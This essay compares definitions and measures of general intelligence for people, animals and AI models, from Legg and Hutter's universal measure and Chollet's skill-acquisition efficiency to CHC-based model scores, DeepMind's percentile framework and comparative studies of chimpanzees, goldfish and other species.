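Anyone who claims that people's general reasoning is declining, or that AI's is catching up, needs a definition of general intelligence that applies to both people and machines. The most practical definitions list separate abilities, so researchers can test people and machines on each one. More theoretical definitions cover any possible agent, but nobody can calculate the scores they define.

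One way to tell the definitions apart is to imagine a model that gets top marks on every written test but retains nothing new from one session to the next. Real models have a milder version of this weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that GPT-6 Astra can invent its own notation in an unfamiliar environment but can't carry it over to the next task.

### Success in every computable environment

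In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute measure, unlike IQ, because machines' performance could differ enormously and keep changing.

In their set-up, an agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. This cycle repeats, and the agent has to work out its goal from the rewards. The formula for its intelligence is

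Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, and π is the agent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. If one environment needs a 3-bit program and another a 10-bit program, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second gains 0.1 from the first and about 0.0004 from the second. The same arithmetic applies to real programs, which are much longer.

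Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence (Occam's razor). Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an IQ test.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. Under this weighting, the ability to manage a hospital would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a hospital takes a very long program to describe. Two agents could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do work people care about and still have nearly equal scores.

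The measure ranks narrow systems sensibly. The computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple program that records which actions have worked, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. People and current language models can both spot simple patterns, so they should rank far above Deep Blue. But nobody can use the formula to tell whether people or the models rank higher.

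One obstacle is that no computer can calculate K in general, because no method can always tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually produce the right output. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version of the measure but acknowledged that building a test from the definition isn't straightforward.

A worse problem is that K depends on the "reference machine", which is roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. Switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of just 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

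Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can distort the ranking. They constructed one that gives most of the weight to a world where any departure from one chosen pattern of behaviour ends all rewards forever. An agent that always presses the same button can then score close to the maximum, while AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped to create, "entirely subjective".

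These reference machines are contrived, so the proof doesn't show that an ordinary programming language would give absurd rankings. But the definition needs a rule that excludes contrived machines, and nobody has found a convincing one. Researchers could require the reference machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that they would then have to choose the standard machine.

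It is unclear how well the model that retains nothing would score on this measure. The model would do well in environments that it can learn within a session. However, even a short program can describe an environment that shows a number once and rewards the agent for repeating it a million steps later. The model would miss those rewards, and nobody can calculate how much that would lower its score.

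### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects an absolute scale of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that any measure must specify a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can properly assess for now. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much the test differs from the practice.

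His formal version has two phases. In training, the system is given examples of a task, produces a program for doing it, and revises the program after each score. In evaluation, the final program is tested on new examples, such as unseen levels of a video game, with no further help from the system that produced it. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

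Adjusting for knowledge and practice matters because developers can otherwise get a high score by giving a system enough of either. If two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 hours and the other after 1,000, a test of skill would rank them equally. Chollet's definition would rank the first far higher if both had started with the same knowledge.

Chollet proposes tests that need only the knowledge people seem to be born with, so that people and machines start from the same point. This knowledge covers the persistence of objects, the idea that some things act towards goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He says the tests should avoid language, arrows and learned concepts such as "cat".

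This definition is hard to apply to current language models because researchers have not agreed on how to compare training on vast amounts of text with a person's childhood. With OpenAI's tools, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, so it learned those games more efficiently if only practice on the games counts. If its earlier training also counts, people may have been more efficient. Chollet also says that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it.

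The definition also leaves out much of what people usually mean by intelligence. A retired engineer who can solve difficult problems but picks up new games slowly might rank below a quick teenager. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is the whole of it. Chollet himself presents the definition only as useful for AI research and accepts that others may be valid.

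The model that retains nothing gets little credit here for its written tests, because they show skill it already has. Its rank depends on how long the comparison lasts. If it learns a game in 10 minutes and a person takes 50, the model is the faster learner in a single session. Over 100 sessions, it would spend 1,000 minutes relearning the game, while the person might need little more than the first 50.

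### Ten abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues measure what a system can do now across ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total. The table shows the share of full marks each model earned.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
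| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

The memory storage tests include recalling yesterday's shopping list and applying a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. A person with no special training can do both. A perfect total score is much harder because it requires mastery of everything tested, from calculus to judging musical notes, so a typical graduate would probably score below 100%.

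Developers can partly hide a model's missing ability by relying on another. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a whole project at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is too expensive and unreliable for work that builds up over weeks. Searching the web can make up for unreliable recall of facts, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience.

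A hypothetical model with full marks in everything except memory storage, where it scored zero, would score 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and say that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit such a system. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

### How GPT-5's 58% becomes 24%

Fourati wants the total itself to reveal such a gap. He starts from a GPT-5 average of 58%, one point above the figure in the table. He then recalculates the average with different values of an exponent *p*:

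average = (mean of each score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 0.5, for example, he takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. GPT-5's roots average about 7.08, which gives 50%. The formula doesn't work when *p* is 0, so he uses the geometric mean instead, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
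| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |

His final score is the average height of the curve through these points. For GPT-5, the midpoints between neighbouring values are 54, 33, 8 and 0, and their mean is 23.75, or about 24%. The same calculation gives about 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% in the middle of GPT-5's column is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. The true geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is zero, because the scores include a zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the choice of number affects the result. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would be about 39% and its final score would rise 12 points to about 36%. No existing memory test is precise enough for a one-point difference to justify such a large change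 in the final score.

Fourati also imagines a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30%. Its ordinary average would be 61%, only 3 points above GPT-5's, but its final score would be about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. The hypothetical model with nine perfect scores and a zero would have a final score of about 38% and an ordinary average of 90%.

The ordinary average assumes that other strengths can make up for a lack of memory, while the stricter score assumes that a severe weakness limits everything else. The stricter assumption is reasonable for a month-long project but not for a single exam question, so neither score suits every use.

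Fourati defends the 24% by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. If the puzzles had been easier, GPT-5 might have scored 58% without being any more general.

### A position among human scores

Google DeepMind's framework compares AI systems with people on each ability separately, so it doesn't require a total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Researchers would test an AI on each ability with questions kept out of its training data, then report where the AI falls in the distribution of adults' scores.

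If 1,000 adults took a reasoning test and a model beat 950 of them, it would be at about the 95th percentile for reasoning. A model that retains nothing could be near the top for reasoning and near the bottom for memory. Readers would see both results and could decide how much each matters for the work they have in mind. This makes the framework the best of these definitions for comparing AI with people.

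A percentile can't distinguish a model slightly better than the best person in the sample from one that is vastly better, because both would be at the top. Population-anchored scales such as Romero and colleagues' can extend beyond the best person in the sample, but they rely on estimates for abilities that very few people have.

DeepMind's framework also lacks many of the tests it needs. In March 2026 the company offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where it saw the largest gaps in existing tests. Recent models seem to struggle with improving on the job, which is part of learning, and with noticing their own poor work, which is part of metacognition. The announcement includes no scores for any model, so the framework is still only a plan for comparing models with people.

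### The argument that AI already qualifies

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current models already have general intelligence. They require sufficient breadth and depth of ability, measured against people. A calculator doesn't qualify because it lacks breadth.

ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* sets out Chen and colleagues' argument in detail. A physicist doesn't have to match Einstein to count as intelligent, and nobody has to control eight arms separately like an octopus. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't need to be perfect, do everything, think as people do or outperform everyone to count as intelligent either.

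They then describe three levels of evidence. The first is passing school exams and holding an adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is making revolutionary discoveries and consistently beating the best experts across fields, which no person does. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the first two levels and that the third would be an unfair requirement. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which people who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 judged it to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be human.

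Chen and colleagues also answer several common objections. Some critics think language models have no model of the world, but the models can predict that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will break and a pillow won't. Others say intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that this confuses success on tests with general intelligence. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that recent claims of its arrival hold only under a weaker definition. Chen and colleagues can reply that people also judge one another's intelligence from performance, but that inference is riskier with AI because its abilities are uneven.

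Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes the different objection that using convincing language as proof of intelligence is circular, because developers build language models to produce it. This is a good reason to discount the 73% result, but it doesn't apply to new mathematical proofs that a computer has checked.

By these standards, the model that retains nothing could count as generally intelligent, since excellent written work can satisfy much of the first two levels. Similarly, few people would say that a person with severe amnesia, who may still reason well and talk about many subjects, had lost all general intelligence. But that person would struggle to learn a new job. The definition can therefore show that a system belongs in a broad category that includes people, but not that it matches them in every important ability.

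Company leaders have made similar claims with less explanation. After Astra's release in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement included a definition or test. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had used a modest standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

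Standards based on money also work poorly when applied to people. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions too, and hardly any person could meet that standard.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun thinks the debate wrongly treats human intelligence as general when it is specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people mistake this range of skills for generality. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, but computers easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

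Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already answered a similar argument from LeCun. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes him calling brains "extremely general". He thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success in every possible environment. In his view, a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time and memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

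The fraction is tiny. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and there are 2^1024 possible rules for assigning yes or no to each setting, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so learning one means memorising about a thousand separate answers. Most people wouldn't call an intelligence narrow because it failed to do that.

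A similar reply applies to Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that the "no free lunch" theorem makes true generality impossible. According to the theorem, no learning method works best on every problem, but the theorem gives patternless problems the same weight as useful ones. A system could still be very good at most problems that have some structure.

LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree partly because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun is describing what people can do with the resources they have. LeCun is right that human ability is not an absolute standard of generality, but this is only a minor problem for definitions that openly use people as the reference. Chollet, for example, agrees that human intelligence is specialised and still measures AI against it.

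Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can fill gaps in human ability. They would judge it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This test is close to Chollet's measure and has the same difficulty with earlier training. They don't say which tasks are important. They criticise OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. Their own proposal seems to need such a list too.

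The model that retains nothing would probably fail their standard, because it couldn't learn a skill that takes more than one session. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, sees a similar gap in today's systems. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he says they still can't learn from experience.

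### Measuring generality separately

Researchers could resolve part of the dispute by measuring how general a system is separately from how able it is. Fourati's scores allow a simple measure of generality, which is the final score divided by the ordinary average. A system that scored 20% in all ten abilities would get 20% at every value of *p*, so its final score would equal its ordinary average. GPT-5's final score is about 40% of its ordinary average, and GPT-4's is about a quarter. By this measure, the uniform system is the most general of the three, although it is also the least able.

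This fits the ordinary meaning of "general" better than a single total does. A person could be more general than a model that beats them in most domains. The model that retains nothing would have a very high average but low generality, with a ratio of about 42%.

The ratio still depends on which abilities researchers include. If they used only written tests that a model can finish in one session, the model that retains nothing would score perfectly on both ability and generality. Adding one test of what it remembers the next day would change the result more than most changes to the formula would.

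## Can species and machines be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Naturalists once ranked living things on a ladder, with simple animals at the bottom and people at the top. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) traces the idea to Aristotle and says it lasted until biologists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein ranks minds in much the same way.

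Some psychologists were still using the ladder in the 1960s. One of them, Bitterman, gave learning problems to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, sorted the results into "ratlike" and "fishlike", and described how behaviour changes "as we ascend the phyletic scale". In 1969 Hodos and Campbell objected that no such scale exists. Evolution produces a branching tree, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. Goldfish and rats have been evolving for equally long since their last common ancestor, so goldfish are not an early version of rats, and comparing the two can't reveal the stages through which intelligence evolved.

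This objection shows that the ladder is wrong as a family history, but it doesn't rule out every ranking, because two species on distant branches can still differ in ability. Greenberg, in a reply to Hodos and Campbell, defends a modified ladder based on levels of complexity. Macphail thinks it would be justified to speak of higher and lower levels if every lineage had added the same mental mechanisms in the same order. If lineages took different paths, two species could each have mechanisms the other lacks, and neither would be a stage on the way to the other.

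### Do other vertebrates differ in intelligence?

Macphail reviewed the experiments on non-human vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between species. An animal can fail a test because it sees the display poorly, isn't hungry enough to work for the reward, or has wings instead of hands. Psychologists call these contextual variables. Researchers can't make a fish and a rat equally hungry, but they can test each species at several levels of hunger and see whether the difference in performance persists. They rarely do, because it means repeating the experiment many times.

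When rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16, they slowed to below the speed of rats that had always got 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, and that fish don't. But rats also fail to show the effect in some conditions, for example when they run for sugar solution instead of pellets. Bitterman himself later found that goldfish can learn that two sights go together, the kind of association he had thought they lacked.

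Macphail therefore proposed that all non-human vertebrates have the same intellect, and that people surpass them because only people have an inborn capacity for language. The goldfish case is a good reason to distrust a single failed test, but a weaker reason to believe that no differences exist, because a supporter of the hypothesis can always blame a failure on an unchecked variable.

*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence: Macphail Revisited* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarised a collection of papers on how Macphail's hypothesis had held up. Almost all the contributors agreed with Macphail that vertebrates don't differ in the kinds of mental ability they have, but most thought he was wrong to deny differences of degree. Those differences depend on the measure, since birds and primates can reach similar final scores on some tasks but differ in how fast they learn or how flexibly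 they use an ability. Several contributors recommended Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that two species are equal from a test too weak to tell them apart.

Two of the papers also questioned whether language separates people from other animals as sharply as Macphail believed. One argued that language combines several abilities, such as imagining other times and understanding other minds, and that some animals have these abilities to some degree.

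### Apes and young children

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared humans with two close relatives, chimpanzees and orangutans, on a much broader set of 16 tasks. The humans were German children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or started school. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and cause and effect. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else sees or wants.

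| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| 105 children | About 68% | About 74% |
| 106 chimpanzees | About 68% | 33–36% |
| 32 orangutans | About 59% | 33–36% |

The children did better than the apes only on the social tasks. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have specialised skills for learning from others, which appear early and help children learn everything else.

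The children scored at least as high as the chimpanzees in both broad domains, but not on every task within them. Chimpanzees did better at following a reward when its hiding place moved, adding quantities, and using a stick to reach food, while children did better at tracking a reward that someone had moved out of sight and at three tasks about causes.

A human experimenter tested every participant, which could have affected the social results because the children had to understand a member of their own species and the apes a member of another. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On the physical tasks, toddlers tied with much older apes (the chimpanzees averaged ten years old), so the tie doesn't suggest that human adults would do no better than apes.

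### Ayumu's memory for numbers

A young chimpanzee named Ayumu is the most famous case of an animal apparently beating people. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007), five numerals appeared at random positions on a touch screen, then turned into white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Random touching would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

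The nine university students in the study got worse as the numerals appeared more briefly. Ayumu's accuracy barely changed, even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen. He got about 79% of those trials right, far more than any of the students. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

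The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised the task for many sessions before the final measurements and the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. This shows that humans can do better than the students' scores suggested, but two people are too few to establish which species learns the task faster. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins quotes a 2010 letter to *Science* complaining that the original claim had spread widely despite this basic error.

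Even if young chimpanzees did remember numerals better than people, this would not put them above people overall. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), a review that repeats the memory claim, also reports that chimpanzees did worse than people at imitation and at matching information across the senses.

### General factors in other species

A scale of intelligence would be easier to justify if one general factor accounted for differences among animals, as *g* does for many of the differences among people. Researchers look for such a factor by giving several tests to animals of one species and checking whether those that do well on one test also do well on the others.

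They have often found that pattern. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds. In mice, the factor accounted for 23–44% of the variation in performance, according to *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species. The figure for people is similar, at about 40%. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) also report evidence for a general factor in pigeons.

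Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, consider these results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They caution that researchers still have to show that the statistical factor reflects flexible reasoning and learning, particularly in primates. In people, *g* predicts school results, job performance and health, but most animal studies have not tested whether it predicts comparable outcomes.

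Critics doubt that the factor can support such a conclusion. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait that could evolve. Another reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017), makes a similar objection in its title.

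One simple alternative is that the tests overlap. If every task in a set requires a bird to learn which colour hides food, a bird that learns associations quickly will do well on all of them. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, raises this possibility and adds that a different selection of tasks can change the estimate of *g*. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that the usual statistical methods for reducing many scores to one factor can also produce spurious results when misapplied.

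Burkart and colleagues also describe a "mutualism" model, in which the factor is real but has no single cause. In this model, abilities start out independent and then help one another develop. For example, a better memory might help an animal learn, and learning more might give it more to remember. Larger brains take longer to mature, which would leave more time for this to happen.

### A factor across people, species or models

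Even if *g* were a real property of people, a similar factor in another group might reflect something else. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any individual is. Because *g* summarises how members of a group differ, an ability that everyone in the group has to the same degree contributes nothing to it, however important that ability is. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, so this skill explains little of the variation among people, but it is one of the largest differences between people and chimpanzees.

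Two abilities can even be positively correlated within each species but negatively correlated across species. Suppose that in each of three species, the animals with better spatial memory are also better at learning from others. If the first species averages 70 for spatial memory and 30 for social learning, the second averages 50 for both, and the third averages 30 and 70, then the correlation between the species' averages is perfectly negative.

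Testing this requires giving many species the same broad set of tasks, and few studies have done so. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues knew of only one meta-analysis that compared primate species across experiments, and it included neither humans nor social tasks.

Scores on different tests appear to correlate far more strongly among AI models than among people. Krakauer's correlations between models' scores on eight benchmarks averaged 0.82. If every pair of benchmarks had that correlation, a single factor would account for about 84% of the variation in scores, roughly twice as much as *g* does in people. In Epoch's data, one capability score per model accounted for most of the variation on well-covered benchmarks.

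As Krakauer warned, progress over time could produce such a factor by itself. For example, four models released in 2024 might score either 20 or 30 on each of two tests, in every possible combination. Four models from 2025 might score 50 or 60 in the same way, and four from 2026 might score 80 or 90. The two scores would be uncorrelated among models from any one year, but their correlation across all twelve models would be 0.96. A fairer comparison with human *g* would use models of similar age, size and training cost.

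The factor among AI models usefully summarises progress, but it can't place people on the same scale, because a person's position on it would depend on correlations among models that may not hold among people.

### When one system ranks above another

Without a shared factor, a ranking has to start from separate abilities. Macphail accepts that it is reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems. Under the strict version of this rule, one system ranks above another without dispute only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

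The scores below are invented, with 100 as the highest possible mark for each ability.

| System | Written reasoning | Lasting learning | Handling objects | Understanding others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95 | 10 | 15 | 70 |
| Adult person | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Chimpanzee | 5 | 50 | 75 | 35 |

The person ranks above the chimpanzee on all four abilities, so no choice of weights can reverse that order. The model is better than the person at written reasoning and worse at the other three, so which of them ranks higher depends on the weights. The same is true of the model and the chimpanzee.

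To put all three in order, someone has to decide how much each ability counts.

| Weights, in the order of the columns above | Model | Person | Chimpanzee | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 47.5 | 77.5 | 41.3 | Person, model, chimpanzee |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 85.5 | 71.5 | 12.3 | Model, person, chimpanzee |
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 26.5 | 79.0 | 54.0 | Person, chimpanzee, model |

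The model scores higher than the person when written reasoning gets more than about 66% of the total weight and the other three abilities split the rest equally. That weighting might suit an employer hiring someone to answer written questions, but not one hiring a nurse.

Weighting abilities equally is also a choice, because the result depends on how finely the abilities are divided, as it did with Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Finer divisions can also undo an undisputed ranking. If we added a single task at which the chimpanzee does better than the person, that pair couldn't be ranked either, as happened when Herrmann and colleagues compared children and chimpanzees on individual tasks.

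Undisputed rankings become rare as the list of abilities grows. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each ability, and the abilities were unrelated, the probability that one of them would lead on all four abilities would be 1 in 8. With ten abilities, it would be 1 in 512. People who lead on one ability tend to lead on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, so reasonable weightings put people in fairly similar orders. This is partly why a single IQ score is useful for people. A model with a very uneven profile could rank high under one reasonable weighting and low under another.

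Counting the abilities on which each system leads can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, even though it seems to avoid the need for weights. Suppose that on three abilities, system A scores 3, 1 and 2, system B scores 1, 2 and 3, and system C scores 2, 3 and 1. A beats C on the first and third abilities, C beats B on the first and second, and B beats A on the second and third.

Each system surpasses another in most domains, but none ranks first. So AI could surpass people in most domains without ranking above them on any scale.

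The same problem arises within a single ability, because tests mix easy and hard questions. Suppose one system answers every easy question and no hard ones, while another answers 60% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 50%. If 80% of the questions are easy, the first leads 80% to 56%, and if only 20% are, it trails 20% to 44%. Dhar and colleagues therefore recommend plotting success against difficulty instead of reporting only an average. They count a system as more general if it succeeds reliably up to some level of difficulty and then declines cleanly.

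### One intelligence or many?

Some researchers take the lack of a neutral weighting as a sign that intelligence is not one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views from realism to pluralism. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists believe that it is a collection of capacities, each suited to particular circumstances, with no common measure.

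Pluralists use navigation as an example. A desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles block the way and landmarks are plentiful. Pluralists conclude that neither tracking distance and direction nor following landmarks is better in general. Realists reply that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that people impose the description "planning a route" on the ant, which has no such problem in mind.

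The realist reply is stronger in this case because researchers can measure whether an animal gets home without knowing how it thinks about the journey. But that measurement doesn't determine how much weight navigation should get relative to other abilities, such as remembering where thousands of seeds are buried, which some birds do extremely well. Realists need a common measure for the whole of intelligence, and agreeing on how to measure individual tasks doesn't provide one.

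Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if pluralists count every way of coping with an environment as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A moderate pluralism avoids this problem by allowing comparisons on particular abilities, and an overall ranking of two systems only when one is at least as good as the other at all of them. The evidence from animals and AI fits this version best.

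### Power to achieve goals

A realist can still object that the moderate view misses an obvious difference: people can capture, move or protect chimpanzees, but chimpanzees can't do the same to people. All the apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested lived in sanctuaries or a care centre that people ran. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, people rank far above chimpanzees regardless of how either scores on a test with a stick.

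This order is useful for some purposes. To judge whether an AI system could get its way against human opposition, someone needs to know what the system can achieve, not whether its abilities resemble a person's. Pluralists can accept this without accepting a single scale of intelligence, and Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that on a pluralist view, properties such as danger may be more useful to study. But the order is clear only when the difference in power is very large. When the difference is smaller, the order again depends on which goals and environments count. For example, a person with a phone and a credit card can achieve much more in a city than in a rainforest.

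Power is also a poor measure of individual minds, because much of what people achieve depends on knowledge that others accumulated. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Adults' mathematics and science depend on language, teaching and writing, which earlier generations developed. An engineer can design an aircraft without first discovering metalworking or calculus.

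The human advantage over chimpanzees therefore comes partly from a greater ability to learn from others and partly from the knowledge available to learn. People today have far more power over nature than people had 10,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same. The two groups would rank far apart by power but might rank equally by innate ability.

Language models learn much of the same knowledge from text that people wrote. An AI system that outperforms one person working alone therefore combines its own abilities with the work of millions of authors. The person remembers less of that knowledge but can normally use libraries, instruments and colleagues. Comparisons of individual ability should limit outside help on both sides, but when comparing power, people should be allowed all the help they can get, including from other people and AI systems that work for them.
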